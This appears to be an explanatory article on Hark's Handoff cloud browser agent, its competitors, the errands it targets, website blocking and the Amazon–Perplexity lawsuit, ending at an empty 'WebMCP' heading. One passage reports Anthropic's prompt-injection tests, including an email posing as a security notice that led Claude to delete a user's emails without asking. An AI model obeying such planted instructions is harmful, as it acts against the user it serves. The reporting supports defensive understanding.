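# Hark's Handoff agent: how it works and how its August 2026 preview was rolled out

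## Browser agents and Hark before August 2026

Handoff is an AI agent that carries out errands on ordinary websites, such as ordering food, booking travel and shopping. Hark, a startup that Brett Adcock founded in late 2025, previewed Handoff on 5 August 2026 and released it to the public on 6 October as part of its assistant, Hark Pro. OpenAI had offered a similar product since January 2025 and Anthropic since August 2025, and both companies had changed their approach more than once before Hark's preview.

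### How an agent uses a website

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal instead of only answering in text. For example, a chatbot can write a shopping list, but an agent can also go to the shop's website and fill the basket. The word has no settled meaning. In *Introducing Operator*, the software developer Willison (2025) called it "notoriously vague" and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had defined agents the same month as AI systems "that can do work for you independently".

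Software can place such an order in two ways. The first is through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another without using the pages made for people. An agent with access to a calendar's API can request next week's appointments and receive them as data. But somebody has to build the API and let outsiders use it, and often nobody has. In *The Rise of Computer Use and Agentic Coworkers*, an essay from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a "long tail" of programs whose APIs are missing or restricted, including much of the older software that large companies run on. Anthropic gives similar examples in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*: internal dashboards, legacy systems and the portals through which suppliers send invoices.

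The second way is to use the pages themselves. A browser agent operates websites by clicking, typing and scrolling as a person does. It is one kind of computer-use agent, a class that also includes agents that operate desktop programs. A website made for human customers already has the buttons and text boxes needed to place an order, so a browser agent can use it even if the owner hasn't built an API. But according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, some sites block automated browsers even when the same site works normally in the user's own browser.

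Browser agents work in a cycle, which OpenAI describes in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), an account of the model behind its first browser agent. The software sends the model a screenshot of the page, along with earlier screenshots and a history of the actions so far. The model reasons in text about the state of the task and what to do next, then outputs an action, such as a click, a scroll or some typing. The software carries out the action with a virtual mouse and keyboard and takes a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user, such as login details. Some models read the page's underlying code instead of screenshots. Developers had told Zhou and colleagues that this was often good enough, and in many cases faster and more accurate.

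A browser agent can go wrong at any step of a long errand, and early results were uneven. In January 2025 OpenAI published a handful of trials, with ten attempts at each task. The agent added a seven-item shopping list to the to-do service Todoist all ten times, but only three times did it find a suitable Seattle townhouse on the property site Redfin, within limits on price, size and energy efficiency. A search for a London concert hall succeeded eight times when the prompt gave exact hours and pointed to the site's filters, and three times when it did not. Much stronger models have since replaced that one, so the results are useful mainly for showing that unfamiliar page layouts and loosely worded requests made tasks difficult.

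Many errands also require an account. When a user logs in, the website usually stores cookies, small pieces of data that the browser sends back with each later request, so that the site continues to treat that browser as logged in. This logged-in period is called a session. Because cookies belong to one browser, an agent in the user's own browser starts with every session already open there, while an agent on a remote computer has none until the user logs in on that computer. The new session then lasts until it expires or the user clears the browser's data.

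### Operator, ChatGPT agent and Claude for Chrome

OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. Anthropic had demonstrated computer use in October 2024, and Willison thought the two interfaces looked very similar. Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's computers, and the user could take control of it at any point. The examples in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) were consumer errands: restocking groceries on Instacart, ordering an enamel mug on Etsy, and booking a campsite on Hipcamp. OpenAI was also working with DoorDash, OpenTable, Priceline, Uber and other companies whose sites Operator would visit. Operator did not technically need their cooperation, but a company that welcomes an agent is less likely to block it.

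Six months later, on 17 July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into a broader product called ChatGPT agent. It combined Operator's control of websites with deep research, a tool that gathers and summarises information from the web. The agent had a virtual computer, which is simulated in software on a company's servers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the model could choose between a visual browser, a simpler text-only browser, a terminal for typed commands and direct access to APIs. It could download a file in the browser, alter it with a command in the terminal and open the result in the browser. Pro subscribers could send it 400 messages a month and other paying users 40.

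The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, which relays reporting by The Information, put the agent's peak at four million paying users a week around launch, or about 11% of all paying subscribers. Within months, the number had fallen below one million. Some users could not work out what the agent was for, and others did not know it existed. Slowness, unreliability and security problems also put people off. These figures are second-hand, but they matter for Hark's later bet because they suggest that a working browser agent does not by itself give people a reason to use it.

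By late 2026 both OpenAI products were gone. The Operator website has closed, and OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI introduced Work on 9 July 2026 as an agent for longer tasks that end in a finished document, spreadsheet or report, and it includes a browser on a remote computer. At first Work was a step back for running errands. On OpenAI's community forum, in the thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user complained that Work could open LinkedIn but could not continue once the site required a login. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Work's browser on web and mobile became able to use some signed-in websites on 25 August 2026. Hark had previewed Handoff on 5 August, before Work could do this.

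Anthropic instead put its agent in the user's own browser. Claude for Chrome, announced on 26 August 2025, is an extension for Google's Chrome browser that lets the Claude model see the current page, click and fill in forms. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025), the pilot was open to only 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month.

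The extension uses the logins already in the browser, so the user does not have to sign in again, but the agent can also reach the user's email and other open accounts. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document so that the agent follows them instead of the user's request. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email posing as a security notice said to delete messages, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The new safeguards cut the rate to 11.2%, which Anthropic considered too high for a general release. Remote browsers start with fewer accounts exposed, but an attacker can still target any account the user has logged in to there.

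Anthropic then opened the beta to all paid plans on 18 December 2025, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, and made the product, by then called Claude in Chrome, generally available on those plans in August 2026. It had also replaced its original attack test with a harder one. With all safeguards on, Anthropic found that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Also in August, Anthropic merged the extension's side panel with Claude Cowork, its assistant for longer office tasks. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* gives the example of a budget spreadsheet that Claude fills in from several suppliers' invoices. Both companies had therefore moved their browser agents into products for work, though people could still use them to buy groceries.

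### Hark up to July 2026

Hark's founder, Brett Adcock, had no record in consumer software of this kind. He co-founded Vettery, an online recruiting marketplace that the staffing company Adecco bought for $100 million, and then founded Archer Aviation, an electric aircraft maker that went public in 2021. He later founded Figure, which develops humanoid robots, and Cover, which works on detecting weapons in schools. The Next Web's *Brett Adcock’s AI hardware startup Hark raises $700m at $6bn valuation* presents his record of shipping hardware as the best argument for backing Hark. Adcock still runs Figure, which investors valued at $39 billion in 2025, while leading Hark.

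An internal memo to Figure's employees and investors, which The Information obtained in late 2025, first revealed the new company. Mike Kalil's *Figure AI CEO Launches New $100M Embodied AI Lab* summarizes the memo: $100 million of Adcock's own money, a computer cluster that had just begun running, and a plan for "human-centric" AI that thinks proactively. Kalil guessed that Adcock wanted to profit from the data Figure's robots collect. Hark announced nothing in the following months that supported this guess, and the two companies stayed separate.

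In its public announcement on 24 March 2026, Hark described itself as an AI lab building a "universal interface" between people and machines, and said it would develop its own models, software and devices together. The models were to be multimodal, handling speech and images as well as text. They would also remember a user's preferences and goals, hold spoken conversations in real time, and anticipate the user's needs. Hark had more than 45 staff and had signed a deal for thousands of Nvidia B200 chips, due in April. It planned to use them for both pre-training, the initial large-scale training of a model on raw data, and post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks.

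Hark's best-known recruit was Abidur Chowdhury, who leads design. Hark introduced Chowdhury as the lead designer of the iPhone. Observer's *Flying Car Billionaire Brett Adcock Launches Startup to Build Personal A.I* (2026) describes a more modest role, in which Chowdhury spent seven years as an industrial designer at Apple and worked on iPhone and Mac products, including the iPhone Air. The article also names five senior researchers Hark hired from Meta's Superintelligence Lab. By Hark's account, the rest of the team included researchers with experience in large-scale model training, speech systems and multimodal data, and hardware engineers from Apple, Tesla and Meta.

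Devices were a large part of the plan. Days after the announcement, Adcock told Bloomberg that Hark was working on "a family of AI devices both for yourself and for the home" (Curry, 2026, *Figure AI Founder Bets on ‘Family’ of AI Devices*). The devices were to follow shortly after Hark's first model, which was due in the summer and would focus on speech and memory.

Adcock had been Hark's only funder until the company announced a Series A of more than $700 million on 21 May 2026. The round valued Hark at $6 billion, including the new money. Parkway Venture Capital led it, and the other investors included Nvidia, which also supplied Hark's chips, and the venture arms of AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Hark had about 70 employees at the time and had expected to reach 100 by the middle of the year.

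The investors had seen more than the public had, and Chowdhury said that a series of demonstrations had impressed them, but declined to give TechCrunch new details. TechCrunch's *Hark raises $700M Series A for its secretive ‘universal’ AI interface* (2026) called the company's silence perhaps the most notable thing about the round. Chowdhury also said that AI products were helping people make software, but that nothing yet really helped "the normal person". OpenAI had been offering to order people's groceries since January 2025, and The Decoder's figures suggest that the gap Chowdhury saw was closer to a lack of products that people kept using.

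Hark had promised to release its first multimodal models and offer early access to a "personal AI platform" in the summer, with devices to follow. As of May it had not shipped a product, and The Next Web noted that it had not disclosed its hardware's form, price or where it would be sold. Neither of Hark's two announcements mentioned a browser agent. The closest hint was TechCrunch's report that the platform would work with existing products and services.

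## How Handoff carries out a task on its virtual computer

The user starts a Handoff task by asking for something in ordinary language, such as dinner from a particular restaurant. Hark then creates a virtual computer on its servers and opens a browser there. The model reads the page, outputs a click, a keystroke or a scroll, and reads the page again to see the result, repeating this cycle much as OpenAI's Operator does.

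### The virtual computer

Handoff operates its browser "through a dedicated virtual computer", according to Hark's press release of 5 August (Hark, 2026). That computer has a browser, a file system and a terminal. A virtual computer is software that gives programs memory, storage and a network connection, as a physical computer would. One large server can therefore run many virtual computers side by side and keep them separate.

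Handoff works mostly through a browser, which loads pages, receives the model's clicks and typing, and stores the cookies that keep the user logged in to a website. Hark started with the browser because, according to its internal research, 74.9% of all computer use happens in one. Hark did not explain in the press release how it measured this.

The agent uses the file system to store files it downloads or needs to upload, such as a return label that a shop issues as a PDF or an attachment that a form requires. It can type commands in the terminal for jobs that are awkward with a mouse, such as adding up a column of prices or renaming twenty files.

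Documentation from BrowserOS, which makes a browser with a built-in agent, describes what access to files and commands adds. By default, its agent can only work with browser tabs. A feature called Cowork adds seven tools that let the agent read, write, edit and search files and run commands. Cowork uses a folder on the user's own machine, whereas Handoff's files are on Hark's. A mistaken command in Handoff could therefore spoil the task but could not delete anything from the user's laptop. The errands in Hark's press release, such as ordering dinner and booking flights, need little beyond the browser.

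It is less clear what happens to the computer when the task ends. "Dedicated" could mean a new machine for every task or one that Hark keeps for each user, and the press release does not specify which. If Hark deletes the machine, its cookies and downloads are deleted too, and the user may have to log in again next time. Keeping the machine would be more convenient, but accounts would stay logged in and old files would remain on a company's server between tasks. According to VentureBeat's *AI startup Hark unveils first product*, Hark promised to give more details about the security and privacy of data on these computers when the product reached the market.

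### What the model reads

A browser turns a web page's code into a tree of elements, such as headings, text boxes and buttons, and then draws the page from that tree. An agent can therefore read the page's structure, its picture, or both. Operator's model worked from screenshots, and some other agents read only the code. In *Hark previews its browser use agent for completing tasks*, Mehta reported for TechCrunch that Handoff uses both a site's structure and visual data to decide whether to click or type.

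The page's structure and the picture can each supply information the other lacks. The structure usually contains a button's exact wording and position, even when the button is too far down the page to appear in the picture. But it can also contain elements that nobody can see or use at that moment. The picture might show that a cookie banner is covering the button, or that an unlabelled icon is a shopping basket. Reading both takes more computation, since the structure of a busy shopping page can be very large and the model has to process it again after each action. Hark has not published how much of the structure Handoff's model receives.

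Other companies were also building tools for agents that need both screenshots and a page's code. Two days after Hark's preview, iClarified's *Cloudflare Launches Kitesurf, a Browser Built for AI Agents* (2026) covered a cloud-hosted browser from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Kitesurf is meant to capture both using less memory and processing power than Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based.

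Hark also said that Handoff can figure out how to use websites it has never encountered. Older automation usually could not, because a programmer had to write a script for each site, with instructions such as "find the element named checkout-button and click it". The script would fail if the site's owner renamed the button. A model that identifies a button by its wording and appearance needs no such script, so it might succeed on a new site, though testing is needed to show how often.

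### An order, action by action

The following order is an illustration, not a record of Handoff at work, and the restaurant, pages and screen positions are invented. The user asks for a mild vegetable pad thai and a portion of spring rolls from Lotus Kitchen, delivered to their home. The numbers in brackets are distances in pixels from the left and top edges of the screen.

| Step | What the page shows | What the model outputs |
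|---|---|---|
| 1 | A delivery site's home page, with restaurants near Hark's data centre | Click the address box (512, 88) |
| 2 | A cursor in the address box | Type the user's address and press Enter |
| 3 | Restaurants near the user's home | Click the search box (790, 88) |
| 4 | A cursor in the search box | Type "Lotus Kitchen" and press Enter |
| 5 | Two restaurants with similar names | Click the exact match (340, 410) |
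| 6 | The top of the menu, with no pad thai in view | Scroll down |
| 7 | Vegetable pad thai, with an "Add" button | Click "Add" (905, 366) |
| 8 | A panel with a compulsory choice of spice level; the basket is still empty | Click "Mild" (560, 430) |
| 9 | The same panel, with its "Add to basket" button now active | Click "Add to basket" (640, 702) |
| 10 | One item in the basket; spring rolls further down the menu | Click "Add" beside the spring rolls (905, 588) |
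| 11 | Two items in the basket | Click the basket (1180, 40) |
| 12 | Both dishes, the address and the total | Stop and report to the user |

At step 8, the page differs from the model's prediction. On many menus, clicking "Add" puts the dish straight into the basket, so it was reasonable to predict that the item count would rise from zero to one. A fixed script written for such a menu would move on to the spring rolls, and its next click would land on the panel or do nothing. An agent that reads the page after every action can detect that the basket is still empty and deal with the panel first.

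The request specified the spice level, "mild". If it hadn't, the model would have had to choose one or ask the user. A sold-out pad thai would be even harder to handle, because the model could easily find a similar dish but the user might not want it.

Mistakes add up over an errand of this length. Researchers who build agents that operate screens often report a step success rate, the share of single actions that are correct. *HiconAgent* (2026), a paper on one such agent, calls it a standard measure. If an order takes twelve actions and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve are correct is 0.98¹², or about 78%. At 95% per action, it falls to about 54%. An agent that notices a wrong click and undoes it will finish more often than these figures imply.

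Hark has also shown real orders, but only in demonstrations. In an August video, Adcock asked for a bouquet of particular flowers and "some of the florist's choice", a phrase that probably doesn't exactly match any button on a florist's site. Mehta pointed out that the video showed only part of the process, so viewers could not judge how well the agent worked.

A fuller demonstration came with the October release. *This Startup Led by an Ex-Apple Designer Thinks a GUI for AI* (Wong, 2026) described a video call in which Chowdhury asked Handoff to order a Filet-O-Fish from McDonald's through DoorDash. Handoff clicked through the website for several minutes, until Chowdhury only had to confirm the payment. Wong remarked that ordering in the DoorDash app would have been quicker. Chowdhury answered that the time was free for other things, such as the call. Hark picked this one simple order, so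 it shows that the agent can complete the steps but not how reliably.

### Action prediction

Hark describes Handoff's model as different in kind from a large language model. According to Mehta, the company claims that its model predicts the next action, such as a click or keyboard input at a specific place on the screen, rather than the next token, as language models do.

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. A language model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this step to produce longer outputs.

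But an action can itself be a piece of text. The first click in the example could be written as click(512, 88), which a model might handle as six tokens: the word "click", an opening bracket, 512, a comma, 88 and a closing bracket. If *s* stands for everything the model has read, including the request and the page, and *a* is an action made up of the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, then the probability of the action is

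P(*a* | *s*) = P(*a*₁ | *s*) × P(*a*₂ | *s*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₖ | *s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ₋₁).

Each factor on the right is an ordinary next-token prediction, so a model that predicts tokens also predicts actions, as long as it has been trained to write them and software carries them out.

Such a model could instead have a final layer that scores the kinds of action (click, type, scroll) directly and gives the position as a pair of numbers, without writing anything out. This design would differ in a real way from a language model, and it could save time because the model would produce an action in one pass instead of six. Hark's description, as Mehta relays it, fits either design.

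The available evidence suggests that Handoff produces its actions as tokens. Hark made Handoff by further training an existing model, and existing models that can read both text and images mostly produce their output as tokens. Hark also advertises a token price for Handoff, which would be odd if the system did not process tokens, although the price could refer mainly to what the model reads. Researchers also routinely use token-predicting models to produce actions. *HiconAgent*, for example, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model for text and images, and measures whether the resulting agent chooses the right type of action and the right place on the screen, which are the two things Hark says its model predicts.

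"Action prediction" probably describes what Hark trained the model to do. That training can still matter a great deal, because a model that has learned mostly from text may identify a checkout page but click slightly to the left of the button. Developers usually correct this by training the model on recordings of people completing tasks, then having it practise and rewarding successful attempts. Hark may well have done something similar, but it has not described its training in enough detail to tell.

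In August, Hark used the phrase for the agent's own next click, but it also has a second meaning in current research. The project *Learning Next Action Predictors* trains models to predict what a person will do next on their own computer. After reading the reviews of a paper, a researcher might check some experiments and then message the co-authors to divide up the revisions. Hark has promised an assistant that anticipates its users' needs, which is close to this second meaning.

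### Post-training first

In March, Hark planned to do both pre-training and post-training on its new chips. When it previewed Handoff, it had only post-trained the model, which someone else had pre-trained. Hark planned to start its own pre-training later in 2026.

Hark said it started with post-training because this let it refine its data pipeline, training infrastructure and techniques more quickly. That is plausible, since pre-training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a flaw in the data may not show until much of that time has passed. Post-training a finished model takes far less computation, so a team can train a version, see where it fails on real websites, change the data and try again. Much of what Hark learned this way should carry over to a model of its own, including how to collect useful examples of errands and how to run large numbers of browsers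 for practice.

The base model limits what post-training can achieve. If the base model often misreads small print in images, Hark can reduce the problem with more examples but may not be able to eliminate it. If Hark pre-trained its own model, it could include web pages and actions from the beginning.

VentureBeat reported that Hark had not named the base model or the training data. The base model must be able to read images, and Hark must have had some way to train it further. Hark could have used an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, or made an arrangement with the model's developer. Nothing Hark published in August firmly indicates which it did.

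Because Hark did not name the base model, it is hard to know how much of Handoff is Hark's work. Hark's contribution may be modest if the base model could already operate websites well, or large if it barely could. If outsiders knew which model it was, they could run it on the same tasks and measure the difference. They can do this for HiconAgent, which names its exact base model and describes its training in detail, including the eight trial outputs that the model produced at each update. Companies often withhold such details, but Hark called its publication a research preview and presented Handoff as the best web-browsing agent in the world.

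The missing training data is also needed to check Hark's claim about unfamiliar websites, because only that data would show which websites the model had practised on.

### Cloud browsers and local browsers

Handoff uses a browser in the cloud, whereas Anthropic's Claude for Chrome works in the user's own browser. Google was moving in the same direction as Anthropic. Less than a week before Hark's preview, Mangalam (2026) reported in *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* that Google's agent could now run errands through the accounts already open in Chrome. The choice between a cloud browser and a local one affects how much the agent can do at once, what it can reach and how websites treat it.

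A cloud browser does not depend on the user's device. Anthropic says the cloud version of Claude Cowork keeps working after the user closes the laptop and runs scheduled tasks with no device online. It also says Claude can use the browser built into its desktop app only while the app is open and online, even when the rest of a Cowork task is running in the cloud. That is a strong argument for using a cloud browser for an errand that takes several minutes and that somebody may have requested from a phone.

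Cloud browsers also make it easier to work in parallel. Chowdhury gave Wong the example of finding a nearby dentist who had appointments at a suitable time and accepted the user's insurance. Handoff could open several browsers, check dentists' websites at the same time and narrow down the options. Wong found this more convincing than the burger example. Several browsers on a laptop would compete for computing power with whatever else the user is doing. In the cloud, the company pays for the extra computing, so a lighter browser such as Cloudflare's could be attractive. Parallel work suits searching better than buying, because two browsers logged in to the same shop will often share one basket.

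An agent on Hark's computer cannot open the user's files or use the accounts in the user's browser, which limits what a mistake or an attack can reach. But it also cannot use anything that only the user's machine can access. Nous Research, which develops the open-source Hermes agent, explains in its documentation that a browser on the user's own computer can open pages hosted on other machines on the local network, such as those in the same house or office, which a browser in the cloud normally cannot do. This matters little for ordering dinner, but it would rule out many of the internal company tools for which Anthropic recommends its extension.

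The main inconvenience of Handoff's computer is that it starts without any logins, so Hark had users connect their accounts to it. Another approach is to copy login sessions from the user's own browser. According to CloudStation's *Browser Extension Privacy Policy*, the company's extension copies the user's cookies for LinkedIn, Reddit, GitHub and several other sites to a remote computer, where AI agents can use them. This saves the user from logging in again, but anyone who obtained the copied cookies could also use the accounts, often without a password.

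Websites may also flag a cloud browser as possible automated traffic because of the internet address it sends with each request. A home connection's address belongs to a consumer internet provider, while a cloud browser's usually belongs to a data centre. Few people shop from data centres, but a lot of automated traffic comes from them, including programs that copy prices or try stolen passwords. A site may respond with a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, or refuse the connection. An agent in the user's own browser has the user's usual address and cookies, so it is less conspicuous, though a site can still detect it from the way it clicks and types.

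This could be a serious problem for Handoff, because an errand fails if the shop's website will not load. Hark told reporters that Handoff could easily navigate Target, Walmart, OpenTable and LinkedIn. Its press release does not mention blocking or whether those companies had agreed to let the agent in. When Hark released a Mac app at the end of October, it could have tried using a browser on the user's own computer. *Hark’s free AI assistant arrives on Mac* (Vargas, 2026) reported that the app still ran its errands through a cloud computer.

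## The food, travel and shopping tasks Handoff was built for

Most of the errands in Hark's August preview are ones people already do themselves, such as ordering dinner or reserving a table. In its press release, Hark named DoorDash, Uber Eats, three airlines and LinkedIn. Mehta added Target, Walmart and OpenTable, which Hark had given as examples of sites Handoff could navigate, and included a longer list of tasks.

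| Kind | Errand | Sites named |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Order dinner from start to finish, or a coffee | DoorDash, Uber Eats |
| Food | Reserve a table | OpenTable |
| Travel | Compare prices and book flights | United, Delta, American |
| Shopping | Buy essentials | Target, Walmart |
| Shopping | Order a bouquet | None |
| Recruiting | Research candidates and message them | LinkedIn |
| Research | Gather information from several sources | None |
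| Returns | "Filing returns" | None |

Mehta did not link Target, Walmart and OpenTable to particular errands, so their places in the table are inferred from what each site offers. "Filing returns" could mean sending goods back to a shop or submitting a tax return, and the tax return would be a much riskier job to give an agent. Research is the safest errand on the list because it doesn't require buying anything or contacting anyone.

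### Food

Delivery menus and fees change during the day. A restaurant may run out of a dish or close early, and the delivery fee may rise when drivers are busy. Service charges and the tip are added to the menu price at checkout. If the user asks for dinner under $25, the agent may have to fill a basket and reach the checkout to find out whether the order qualifies, then remove something if it doesn't.

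Food requests also tend to leave choices open, as "Get me a pizza" does with the restaurant, the size and the toppings. The agent can ask, but each question uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save. If it guesses wrong, the user may have to pay for the meal anyway, because a restaurant that has started cooking may not refund a cancelled order.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told analysts that the median customer takes 90 seconds to place an Uber Eats order (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*). Handoff needed several minutes to order one burger in its October demonstration, so it doesn't save much effort on a small order.

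Few people have used agents for food so far. In the week of Halloween, Uber counted 500 Uber Eats deliveries and four rides booked by agents, out of 320 million rides and deliveries. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said agents had placed "maybe several hundred orders" with the company since they began operating. Uber may have missed some, because an agent that clicks through the ordinary pages can look like a customer. But agents would make up 1% of Uber's total only if it had missed more than 6,000 agent orders for every one it counted.

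Long grocery lists may suit AI better than single meals. Uber Eats' own Cart Assistance tool fills a basket from a photo of a handwritten list or a recipe, and Khosrowshahi said baskets filled this way were about twice the average size. That is some evidence of demand for help with tedious orders, though people with long lists may be more likely to use the tool. Handoff also has to compete with assistants like this one, built by delivery services that have direct access to stock and prices.

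### Travel

To compare flights on United, Delta and American, an agent must run the same search on three differently designed sites and then make the results comparable. The lowest fare often excludes things that a slightly higher fare includes. For example, a $210 ticket with a $40 bag fee costs more than a $235 ticket that includes a bag, but only if the traveller has a bag, and the user may not have mentioned luggage.

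Booking forms are difficult because many of their fields depend on one another. Changing the departure date changes the available flights, which changes the fares and seats. An agent that corrects the date late in the process may have to repeat every later step, and the site may have cleared some of its earlier entries without an obvious warning. Fares can also rise between the search and the payment. The agent then needs the user's instructions on whether to accept the new price, choose another flight or give up.

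In a flight booking, the passenger's name must match their identity document, and a ticket for the wrong day may be expensive to change. For flights booked at least a week ahead, US rules require airlines to either allow free cancellation within 24 hours or hold the fare for that long without payment. This helps only if the user checks the booking in time.

Holidays raise a different problem because many people enjoy planning them. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told analysts that 80% of travellers like researching their trips, and that agents accounted for a "very non-material number" of Airbnb's nearly half a million daily bookings. Chesky has a commercial interest, since Airbnb is building its own travel agent. But his argument is plausible for choosing a holiday home, though much weaker for booking a flight to a meeting on a fixed date. Hark's travel example was flights, where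 more of the work is routine.

### Shopping

A search for laundry detergent at Target or Walmart can return dozens of similar products in different sizes, with advertisements among the results. The cheapest bottle may cost more per wash than a larger one. Stock and delivery times also depend on the user's address. The task is much easier if the agent can find the user's last order and buy the same item again, but the agent still needs a rule for when that item is unavailable.

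Shops usually accept returns of household goods, so mistakes matter less than they do with food. Flowers are an exception, which makes the bouquet in Hark's August video a harder test than it may appear. Adcock named particular flowers but also asked for "some of the florist's choice", a vague instruction that Handoff accepted, according to Mehta.

The agent could carry it out in several reasonable ways. If the site sells a mixed bunch under that name, the agent can add one. If the order form has a box for notes, the agent can use it to pass the request to the florist. It could also pick the remaining flowers itself, but then the florist would not have chosen anything. An agent trained mainly to complete the form might not notice the difference, though a person probably would.

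Mehta noted that the video showed only part of the process. A viewer would need to see the finished basket and any note to the florist, and ideally the delivered bouquet, to judge the result. The demonstration is evidence that Handoff can start on a loosely worded order, but it doesn't show whether the agent can finish one correctly.

### Why Hark started with the browser

Adcock said of AI assistants that "you'd never hire an assistant who couldn't use a computer". Hark estimates that 74.9% of computer use happens in a browser. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't show where people want help, because browser use includes watching videos and reading the news, which few people would hand over. If the estimate leaves out phones, it also excludes the apps many people use to order food.

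Hark's other, stronger reason is that few websites have publicly accessible APIs, which its research found, according to TheNote's summary of *AI startup Hark unveils first product*. LinkedIn and Walmart both run APIs for approved partners and sellers, so Mehta's report that Target, Walmart, OpenTable and LinkedIn have no official APIs is too broad. Hark's point still holds in practice, because an ordinary customer's assistant can't simply use those partner and seller APIs to buy detergent or message a candidate.

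A company may also have chosen not to offer an API. If it wants people to visit its pages, where it can show them advertisements and recommendations, it may not want an agent to shop there at all.

### How websites refuse agents

A website can try to detect an agent from its internet address, the way it clicks, or its user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request to identify itself. Software can put almost anything in that line, including the name of an ordinary browser. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?*, Amazon said that an identifying string would let it block the shopping agent of Perplexity, an AI search company. Agent makers therefore have a reason not to identify their agents, since doing so makes them easier to block. Hark did not explain in its press release how Handoff identifies itself.

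If the agent uses a customer's account, the site can also act against that account. LinkedIn's User Agreement forbids members to use bots or other unauthorised automated methods to access the service, add contacts or send messages. Hark's recruiting example, in which the agent researches candidates and messages them, appears to break this rule unless LinkedIn has given permission, and Hark did not announce any. The user could therefore lose access to LinkedIn because of something the agent did.

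Uber's US terms are narrower. They have long barred programs that scrape or mine data from its services or place an undue burden on them, and a single dinner order does not obviously do either. Uber and DoorDash have also been more relaxed in practice. Their executives discussed agents' orders openly with analysts, and Osmonbekov reported that the companies were not blocking outside agents.

Amazon has been much stricter. On 20 September 2026 it began blocking Muse, an assistant Meta had launched that month, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Users saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Days later, TechSpot reported that Amazon planned to block Google's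 and OpenAI's shopping agents too (*Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026).

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details, and bypassed the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon also compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is imperfect, because a delivery app sells a restaurant's food to the public, while an agent places an order for one customer who already has an account.

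### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon had already taken this dispute to court in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent, called the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon. Amazon's technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop had failed to keep the agent out. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

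Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the user. It argued that Comet's users, not the company, were accessing Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. Amazon answered that an agent does much more than a browser that displays pages. According to FindLaw, Perplexity had also accused Amazon of trying to protect its advertising, which Amazon denied.

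In March 2026, a district judge found the question close but sided with Amazon and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban that applies while a case continues. On 4 August, the day before Hark previewed Handoff, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the ban. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages there. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for using the page. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the court concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool.

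EFF, a digital rights group that had supported this view in a brief to the court, called the conclusion legally and technically right. The court also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues because the ruling dealt only with the temporary ban. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and, as Constantin describes it, relies on contract law instead of hacking law. As of late September, no court had decided whether Perplexity was liable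 for breaking Amazon's terms.

The August ruling may not protect Hark, because Handoff differs from Comet on the point that decided the case. Handoff's browser runs on Hark's servers, so Hark's computers contact the shop directly. WSGR, a law firm that advises technology companies, concluded that agent makers should avoid such direct connections. Hark could still argue that the user, rather than Hark, accesses the shop through a computer that Hark provides. The appeals court did not settle that question, because it limited its decision to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon.

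Hark's position looks weaker under an older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), on which Amazon also relied. The Ninth Circuit found that a company had broken the federal law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had given it permission. A similar demand from Target or LinkedIn could therefore put Hark at legal risk. A site that lost in court could still block Handoff by technical means, since the August ruling does not require sites to serve agents.

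### WebMCP

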